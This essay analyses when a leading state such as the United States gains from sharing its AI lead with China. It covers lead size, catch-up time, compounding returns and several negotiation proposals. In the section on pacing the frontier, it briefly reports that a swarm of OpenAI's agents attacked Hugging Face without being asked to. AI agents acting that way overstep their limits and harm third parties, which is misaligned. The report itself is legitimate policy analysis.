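# When a Leading State Gains from Sharing Its AI Lead: Lead Size, Lead Trend and Compounding Returns

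## What a lead in AI is, and what sharing it could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The United States and China do the most to build them, and the United States is ahead. It has tried to protect its lead, mainly with export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. This is a form of holding alone, in which the leader keeps technology, access and control from its rival and continues to compete. The alternative is negotiated sharing, in which the leader gives the rival technology, access or joint control in exchange for something such as restraint, money, inspection rights or a say in the rival's decisions. Which choice is better for the leader depends on how far ahead it is and how its lead will change in the coming years.

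Most current discussion casts the United States as leader and China as follower, but those roles could change. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) draws on interviews with dozens of officials, academics and company staff about American AI exports. Winter-Levy traces much of the American advantage to the chip supply chain, calls that advantage a contingent feature of the present economy, and doubts that the United States and its allies can hold it unchallenged forever. A leader can also lose its place by slowing down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) simulates a leader that normally uses half its compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) for research into stronger models. In this simulation, the leader loses its place only if it nearly stops that research. If it cuts the share to 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months,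 but if the share stays above roughly 0.9 percent, the follower never does. This result depends on the assumption that, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only about an eighth of the leader's full speed.

### Measuring a lead

The lead in months is the time since the leader first reached the capability that the follower has now. If an American model first passed some set of tests in January and a Chinese model first passed it in July, the lead in July is six months. This is the easiest measure to use because release dates are public, but it doesn't measure how different the two countries' systems are in July. That requires the capability gap, which is the distance between leader and follower on some scale of capability.

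The two measures come apart because AI doesn't always improve at the same speed. Take as the scale "effective capability", a rough measure that multiplies the compute behind a system by the efficiency of its developers' methods. If effective capability grows tenfold a year, it grows by the square root of ten in half a year, so a six-month lead is a 3.2-fold gap. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same six months are a tenfold gap. In general the gap is g^(L/12), where g is the yearly growth factor and L the lead in months. A lead can therefore shrink in months while it widens in capability. Suppose it falls from six months to four while growth speeds up from tenfold to a hundredfold: the gap goes from 3.2-fold to 4.6-fold. (A tenfold gap on this scale is a gap in what went into the systems. The difference in what they can do may be much smaller, or occasionally larger.)

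Gan's simulation shows the same thing on a different scale, which runs from 0, a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 months for the second. A six-month lead is a gap of about 0.06 at the start and more than 0.5 when the leader reaches 1.

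Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. Gan explains why closing a six-month lead can take more than six months. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is progress gained from the leader's knowledge by publication, imitation, hiring or theft. Its own research adds a fairly steady amount each month, but diffusion adds a share of the remaining gap, so diffusion slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped.

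Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 units ahead, and each month the follower gains 3.4 units from its own research and 13.2 percent of the remaining gap from diffusion. The follower gains 16.6 units a month at first, but diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. At its initial speed it would catch up in six months, but 31 units remain by then, and closing them takes another six months. Gan's formula for the catch-up time in this simple case is T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, which gives 12 months.

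Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that diffusion would have to supply about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress for the two to be consistent. A follower six months behind would catch up much sooner if it relied less on diffusion and more on its own research. With the leader's compute and no diffusion, it would take 4.4 months. Catch-up time also falls if both sides pause capability progress but keep installing chips. If compute doubles every six months, the 12 months in Gan's main example fall to 8.6 after a one-year pause and 5.7 after a two-year pause, although the capability gap is unchanged.

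The lead trend is whether the lead is growing, steady or shrinking, and how fast. A nine-month lead that was twelve months a year ago is shrinking by three months a year and, if that rate holds, will be gone in three years. A three-month lead that was two months a year ago is growing by one month a year. It is much smaller today, but if both trends hold, the two leads will be equal in a year and a half, at four and a half months.

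One reason a lead might grow is compounding returns, where better AI speeds up AI research and so adds to the lead. Suppose AI tools make the leader's researchers 20 percent faster and the follower's 10 percent faster. After a year, the leader has done 14.4 months of ordinary research and the follower 13.2. The leader has gained 1.2 months of research on the follower with the same number of people and chips, and its better models will widen the gap again the next year. How strong this feedback is in practice remains disputed.

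### What the leader could give

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides what a state could share into the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Much of the report concerns poorer countries, but it also says that a United States in an extremely dominant position might share with competitors, on conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be preserved. Between rivals, the most important properties of a gift are how much it strengthens the recipient and whether the giver can take it back. The forms below are ordered roughly from the smallest concession to the largest.

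The smallest form of sharing is to share safety knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this to a clear benefit to both sides and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American experts could explain without exposing sensitive weapons information. AI safety research can't always be separated from capabilities or sensitive knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more capable. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can reveal what the testers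 know about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verification (ways to check what the other side is doing with its AI) and on shared protocols may suit rivals best. A leader can't take safety knowledge back, but it would seldom want to, since an accident in the rival's laboratory could harm both countries.

Access to a model means that the rival uses it over a connection to the leader's servers without holding a copy. The leader can filter requests, monitor traffic and cut the connection at any time, but it can't take back what the rival has already gained. The rival keeps any software the model wrote. If it has collected enough of the model's answers, it can also train another model on them to copy the first one's abilities, which is called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, cites distillation and evasion of export controls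 as reasons why Chinese developers trail so closely. Anthropic sells this kind of access, so it has a commercial stake in the claim, but distillation is an established technique.

A leader could go further and hand over older technology, such as every research result up to an agreed date, while keeping its most advanced technology to itself. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a mathematical model of technology races. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power. In the model, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The leader can't take back what it has already delivered, but it can withhold the next instalment, and the follower can resume racing if the instalments stop.

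Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Once a state hands them over, it cannot take them back. The recipient can run as many copies as its chips allow, remove the safeguards, train the model further and pass the file on. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a government has nothing to trade in their case. The leader keeps some leverage if it still controls the supply of chips, because weights are worth less to a state that lacks the compute to run them at scale. Sharing the weights of a model two generations old may still give away less than unlimited access to the newest one.

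In a joint laboratory, the rival's researchers would see methods while the leader's staff were still developing them. Bucknall and colleagues mention two projects in which rivals pooled money and expertise, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, which is nine years behind schedule. They also warn that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built infrastructure. The leader can close a laboratory, but the visiting researchers keep what they have learned. Knowledge flowed both ways at Microsoft Research Asia, a company laboratory that Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced the whole field.

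The largest concession is a vote over development, meaning a say in when the leader trains its next system, how fast it proceeds and who may use the result. Unlike the other forms, which share what the lead has produced or is producing, a vote gives others part of the power to decide what comes next. But it is also among the easiest to revoke, because a leader that still runs the data centres can ignore it. Revoking it becomes hard only if the agreement takes something physical, such as the chips or the keys to them, out of the leader's sole control.

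Throughout this list, the leader gives up less when it can cancel what it shares, but it also gets less in return, because the other side could lose access. China would have little reason to dismantle a research programme that takes years to rebuild in exchange for a connection that Washington could cut the next morning.

### The leader's comparison

A rational leader compares the terms on offer with the expected value of holding its lead alone. That value is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. In some, the leader stays ahead and controls what advanced AI makes possible. In others, the follower catches up or overtakes it, or the race ends in a catastrophe for both. Sharing offers the leader a smaller but perhaps more certain share of control. It lowers the danger if the rival's restraint is real, but leaves the leader facing a stronger rival if it isn't. The break-even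 share is the smallest share of future control at which the leader does as well by sharing as by holding alone.

Today's lead matters to this comparison mainly as evidence about the future. Suppose two leaders are each six months ahead. The first has models that speed up its research so much that it expects to be two years ahead when the most important systems arrive, and it puts its chance of sole control at 80 percent. The second loses a month of its lead every quarter to imitation and theft, and puts its chance at 30 percent. If we ignore costs and catastrophes and assume that half of the control is worth half as much as all of it, the first leader should turn down an offer of half and the second should accept. The second also has a reason to hurry, because in a year its lead will be two months and the follower will have less reason to make concessions for a share in it.

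Which measure of the lead to use in the comparison depends on what the leader wants to do with it, because a six-month lead can be plenty for one purpose and useless for another. A leader that wants to pause for safety work needs enough time before its rivals catch up. A leader that hopes for a military or economic advantage needs a wide capability gap while the lead lasts.

The debate over American policy contains roughly four positions. Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead to between 12 and 24 months first, and expects such a lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Others would trade the lead while it is still large, in return for restraint that each side can check. The most detailed scheme of this kind is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Stafford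 and Trager find in *The IAEA Solution* that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. And some people doubt that a frontier lead is worth much. Winter-Levy reports a similar view among supporters of wide AI exports, who suspect that American firms may have no durable advantage over their competitors.

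## The case for widening the lead before negotiating

The fullest statement of this position is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two ways the AI contest between the United States and China could stand in that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models trail by only a few months, which is roughly the gap Anthropic estimated when it published the paper in May 2026. To reach the first, Anthropic wants Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

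The case for widening the lead first is roughly that a long lead gives the leader military and economic power, time for safety work, and better terms from China later. But on this view, the United States has to secure such a lead soon, or it will lose the chance.

### What a long lead would buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be just as decisive. This follows only if AI greatly speeds up weapons research. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or more than ten years of progress each year,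 so a two-year lead would amount to more than 20 years. If AI only doubled the pace, the same lead would amount to four years.

Anthropic makes a more limited claim. It expects armed forces to put new AI abilities to use within weeks, and its example is its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. This is a good reason to be ahead, but it supports a lead of a few months as much as a lead of two years.

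The safety argument does depend on the length of the lead. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to rush through the period when AI systems improve themselves, for fear that China will get there first. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to make sure it controls its systems and still be 18 months ahead. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate.

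However, American companies are also racing each other. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google. A long national lead gives these companies time to be cautious, but it would probably take a law or an agreement between them to make them cautious.

Anthropic thinks time is short because AI is beginning to speed up AI research. Whoever is ahead when these compounding returns become strong may pull away, and controls introduced in 2028 will do less than the same controls in 2026. But earlier warnings of this kind have expired. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs had to improve their security quickly, or they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers are still some months behind. (He may have been right about the leaks, since outsiders can't know everything that spies have taken.)

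Other parts of the argument have changed since 2024. Aschenbrenner thought China could match American compute. He believed its factories could already make good enough chips, and he expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest data centres, which would favour China because it builds power plants faster. Anthropic now argues that China has the talent and energy but can't make enough good chips. Aschenbrenner also described self-improving AI as a future development, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry.

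### Why the leader would give anything up

If the plan works and the United States is two years ahead and pulling away in 2028, it may have little reason to negotiate. If the lead is as valuable as the plan's supporters think, the United States should demand a great deal for any part of it, or refuse to trade.

Aschenbrenner answers this most directly. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States would promise to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in their affairs. The United States would do this to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attack on its AI projects. It would give up very little, because it would keep its lead and share only some of the benefits.

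Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable in a close race, because either side could break it and gain a decisive advantage within months. He would therefore make the deal after the race is settled. But China has most reason to attack just before that, when it can see that it is losing and can still act, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes in this period. An offer made after victory is clear comes too late to remove those incentives. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, on his account, could destroy its nuclear forces.

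Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but it names no technology or control that Washington would offer in return. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) comes closer to an offer. It proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. To join, the Chinese government would have to change how it governs, whereas an arms-control treaty would limit what it builds.

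People who hold this position mostly expect the leader to keep its lead and share benefits with a rival that has accepted its terms. This position is coherent, but it gives China a reason to resist now instead of waiting for the offer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and neither Anthropic nor Aschenbrenner has a full answer.

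The safety argument and the bargaining argument are also in tension, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a race carries a 30 percent risk of a catastrophe in which both sides lose everything, and an agreement would remove that risk. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 60 percent chance of sole control and the follower has a 40 percent chance. Without an agreement, the leader's expected share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it breaks even with 42 percent under an agreement. The follower breaks even with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 28 percent. Any split that gives the leader between 42 and 72 percent therefore suits both.

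If the lead widens, the leader's chance rises to 80 percent and, because it has time to be careful, the risk of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. To accept a deal, the leader now needs at least 72 percent and the follower at least 18. The leader gets much better terms, as Anthropic expects. But both sides will only accept a split that gives the leader between 72 and 82 percent, so the room for a deal has shrunk from 30 points to 10. The cost of inspections or the fear of cheating could easily use up those 10 points. The safer the leader feels on its own, the less it gains from an agreement. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a leader that is far ahead refuses to share.

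### Spending the lead on caution

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was speeding up the development of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

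His views on China are close to those in the May paper. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and asked for action against unauthorised distillation. He also wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres over the internet, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He argued that any slowdown must not let China overtake.

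Amodei treats the lead much as Aschenbrenner did, as a reserve that grows with controls and shrinks with caution. The two texts share a goal but differ on timing. In May Anthropic wanted the United States to build a long lead and didn't propose that anyone slow down. In September Amodei wanted to start using the lead for caution while it was still short. He also wrote that his three steps need not come strictly in order, which leaves room for talks with China before the lead reaches 12 months.

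ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. If the United States alone delayed some capability by a year and China kept its present speed, China would reach it five or six months before the United States. The lead is therefore too short for Amodei's extra year or two unless China slows down too.

That might happen without a treaty, because a follower that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without diffusion from American labs. It concludes that limits on American labs' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer testing before release would probably preserve the lead. But even 13 to 14 months is near the bottom of Anthropic's range, so a lead of 24 months would need another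 source, such as a growing advantage in compute.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up by Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei published a second part on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had delayed by at least six weeks the pretraining of its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it. It says he called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be about a tenth to a quarter of such a lead, though the United States lost less than that because other American labs kept working.

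Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and agrees with him. Anthropic was more worried in its May paper, where it feared that close Chinese competition would discourage caution. But Amodei rejects a full pause. He wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

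### Altman, Trump and Beijing

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed in September that AI companies need to control the pace of frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By November, Altman and Amodei wanted different kinds of limits. Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

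The difference between a speed limit and a ceiling matters to a country that wants to keep its lead. A speed limit lets the leader keep moving, and a follower that depends on the leader may stay about as far behind. A ceiling eventually stops the leader, and the follower then draws level within its catch-up time unless the ceiling rises or the follower stops too.

President Trump wants to stay ahead of China but rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) supports his position. Yet Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, as NDTV notes. Such sales would loosen the export controls that Amodei relies on to protect the lead during a slowdown.

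China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's plan, and the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from AI governance. The plan's last step needs Chinese cooperation, but the plan also asks for controls that China resents. In a reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci writes that the controls may be sound but that calling China a "grave danger" leaves little room for engagement. A supporter of the plan could reply that Beijing will negotiate more seriously with a stronger opponent. Beijing's first reaction doesn't settle this, because governments often reject in public what they later discuss in private.

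### The commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from what it recommends. Chinese developers compete for its customers with cheaper models, and controls on chips and distillation would weaken those developers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) points out that Anthropic released the May paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for a slowdown. The company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay, which the company had already disclosed to investors as a risk in October.

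Amodei replied in the second essay that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead out of caution. He had said in October that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June. The safety rules he proposed in June, which include outside testing and a government power to block a release, would also bind Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

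This is a fair answer about safety rules, which do slow Anthropic down. It is a weaker answer about controls against China, which hurt Anthropic much less than its competitors. Anthropic's interest in the controls doesn't make its argument wrong, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has an interest in the opposite conclusion. But Anthropic's factual claims need support from people who don't profit from them. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. That is partly unfair, since the May paper does answer the worry that controls push China to build its own chips. But Anthropic suggests that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media hoping to influence American policy.

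## The case for trading the lead while it is large

Anthropic warned in May that the chance to secure a long American lead might not stay open. Someone who shares that worry could argue instead that, if the lead is likely to shrink anyway, the United States should trade it now, while China still wants what the United States can offer. Three proposals would have the United States give up some or all of its lead through a joint laboratory, a slowdown that both countries can inspect, or a share for China in the control of American AI. Each proposal depends on a different belief about the lead.

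### A lead that loses value

The argument for hurrying is that the leading state will have less to offer as its lead shrinks. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and loses two months of its lead each year. If it shared all its technology today, China would gain eight months of progress. The same offer would bring China six months in a year's time and nothing in four years. Some people think the lead is mostly gone already. Fortune (2026) quotes a Stanford study from April, which found that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead".

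The weak point in this argument is that China can make the same calculation. If it expects to catch up in four years without a deal, a deal only gets it there sooner. China wouldn't accept lasting limits on its own AI for that, and it would reject any terms worse than those it could get by waiting. So if both sides expect the lead to shrink, the leading state can get less for it today as well as next year.

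China does have a reason to settle early if each further year of racing might bring a war or an accident that ruins both countries. It also has a reason if it isn't sure that the lead will shrink. Compounding returns could turn an eroding lead into a growing one, so Washington can fear that its lead will shrink while Beijing fears that it will grow. Suppose the United States puts its chance of sole control at 50 percent and China puts its own at 35. Any split that gives the United States between 50 and 65 percent then looks better than racing to both, even if the race carries no danger. If they put their chances at 60 and 55 percent, no split satisfies both unless the race is dangerous. The best time to trade is therefore when both governments are pessimistic about their own prospects, which may not be when the lead is largest.

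### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of an AI race could gain unassailable military dominance, which gives whoever falls behind a strong reason to attack before the race is over. They think both countries would be safer if they obtained the most powerful AI at the same time. They reject disarmament as a way to make both safer. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals, but giving up frontier AI would also mean giving up the medicines and economic growth it could bring.

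Goldstein and Salib's proposal relies on a model being a file that anyone who holds it can copy for free, and that one country can use without getting in another's way. The leader could therefore let the follower catch up at once. But neither side would believe a simple promise to share, because the other could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. Under the proposal, a leading American company would instead merge with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged company so that it stays the best laboratory in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, which is used to run finished models, roughly equally.

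Under this plan the United States gives up its whole lead in models and much of its lead in compute. In return it no longer risks coming second, China loses its reason for a preventive attack, and the laboratory can take its time over safety. The bargain makes sense only if the American lead is insecure and a lead in AI can turn into dominance, through compounding returns or otherwise, because without that prospect nobody needs protection from it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the leader's break-even share rose from 42 to 72 percent as its lead widened, so it should accept an equal split before the lead widens and refuse one afterwards.

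The split of compute is the hardest part for the United States to accept. Goldstein and Salib include it because a model is of little use to a country that can't run it. With 10,000 times less compute than its rival, a country could run only one copy for every 10,000 of the rival's. But including compute weakens their claim that the United States loses nothing by sharing. It can share a model and still use it, but Americans can't use a chip that sits in a Chinese data centre. If the United States had five times as much inference compute as China, it would have to hand over 40 percent of its own to equalize the two.

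Compute is also probably the part of the lead that would last longest, since a rival can copy a method in months but needs years to build chip factories. If the United States offered a smaller share, China would have an equal model but could run far fewer copies of it, which is the kind of inequality the proposal is meant to remove.

A joint laboratory also does not fully solve the problem of secret models. Either government could take what the laboratory learns, add work of its own in a hidden project, and pull ahead. Goldstein and Salib count on the laboratory having so much talent and compute that it remains at the frontier. That is more plausible if both countries commit nearly all of their talent and compute, which would require each to give up even more.

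### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls it fundamentally an arms control deal. In the scenario, the American lead disappears because the United States slows down and stops keeping secrets, not because it gives China a laboratory or chips.

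The two governments would first license all new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side may inspect. The fullest summary is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario. It reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop. Companies would go on training models in the monitored data centres, below a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them to work on safety.

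Companies would also publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that slower progress and open research would naturally let other companies and countries catch up. He sees this as a benefit because he fears what a few executives or a president could do with sole control of superintelligence.

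The United States would even give up the chance to outgrow China. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, America's would be nine times bigger than China's after ten years. The plan therefore has both countries limit AI-driven growth.

In return, the United States gets time, without having to worry that China will use it to overtake. Kokotajlo values this highly because he thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on humanity. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan, and its authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. He doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other. His model is the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together and exchanged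 supplies while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects China to agree because China has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This reasoning holds only if China believes that the American lead will last or grow. If China expected to catch up by itself, a tie would be worth much less to it. The wasting-asset argument rests on nearly the opposite assumption. Plan A also depends on strong compounding returns. If better AI speeds up research only a little, there is no runaway progress to prevent, and the United States would be publishing its secrets for little benefit.

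Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Like ChinaTalk, he expects China to slow down when the United States does, because it relies on American work. If he is right, the United States can gain some time without giving anything in return. But China's reliance on American work also means that the United States would give up a large advantage by publishing its research. The plan tries to make the deal reversible by having both sides destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a collapse would leave them with roughly the compute they had before. No one can make published research secret again, however, so after a collapse China would return to the race with the same methods as the United States.

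Readers of the announcement also worried that someone might use published research to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One wanted to restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers, and to have Chinese officials and scientists work inside American labs and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know any highly efficient method and could each use it in secret.

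The political objection is harder to meet. China wants algorithms, time to catch up, and a place near the frontier. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. He also thinks Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. If the two countries cared only about their relative positions, a deal would be almost impossible, since whatever one gained the other would lose. The AI Futures Project can answer that both gain from avoiding a catastrophe. But an American president who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent will not give up a lead to remove it, however good the inspections are.

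### A share of control

Some writers on AI governance think the United States should propose a larger trade, in which China stops developing its own most advanced AI in exchange for real power over the American programme. They argue that China would not stop for anything less. They distinguish power from benefits such as money, medicines and monitored access to a model, which leave the balance between the two countries about where it was. Power includes unmonitored access to the best models, military technology and a binding vote on development. The line is blurry, since a large enough payment that the giver can't take back also shifts the balance.

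The argument is that China might not trust a promise of benefits alone, because Washington could cut them off at any time. China might think it safer to attack American data centres than to close its programme on those terms. A share of control would let China block the uses it feared most.

The United States would keep the only frontier programme and would not have to publish its methods or hand over chips. It would give up sole control over what that programme builds and who uses it, and the race would end. This proposal requires a larger and more secure lead than the other two. A follower might agree to close its own programme in return for a vote in the American one if it expected compounding returns to leave it years behind, but it would be foolish to do so if it were six months behind and gaining.

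However, the prospect of the United States getting far ahead in AI, which makes China willing to sign, also makes the American promise hard to believe. A country with AI far ahead of everyone else's could break any agreement, because sanctions and other penalties would no longer hurt it. The United States would therefore have to share control before it reached that point, through something physical such as shared keys to the data centres. China could also protect itself by halting its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. But the quicker China could restart, the less the United States would gain from the agreement.

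The United States could make a smaller offer and keep its lead. It would share defensive tools, such as systems that protect computer networks, in exchange for an end to the theft of model weights and to the riskiest research. It would probably get restraint on a few dangerous projects, and China would go on competing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to stop the race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and people could go on using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside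 a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which would let developers get around the limit on operations. The United States and China would lead the council that oversees the agreement.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think the lead is too short to make superintelligence safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, whereas the safety work might take decades. Even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be far too short. And if nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't much matter which country built it. Their case therefore depends heavily on how hard AI is to control, and very little on the size or trend of the lead.

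They add that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Whether that justifies giving up a lead depends on how bad extinction is compared with losing the race. Suppose the leader values sole control at 1 and losing at 0, and that racing carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and an 80 percent chance of winning if extinction is avoided. If extinction is also worth 0, the expected value of racing is 0.72, and the leader should demand a lot before it stops. If extinction is worth minus 10, the expected value is 0.72 − 1 = −0.28, and the leader should give up its whole lead for an agreement that removes the risk. People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about how much of the lead to give up, because some see extinction as a very bad defeat and others see it as far worse than any defeat.

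The leader would bear this loss at the start, while the benefit depends on the ban lasting. Scher and colleagues admit that the ban might fail, through hidden state projects or countries that refuse to join. They also say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What the two governments have done

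Washington and Beijing have since taken a few steps of that kind. They held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced that the visit had produced a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

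Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that nobody should have illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

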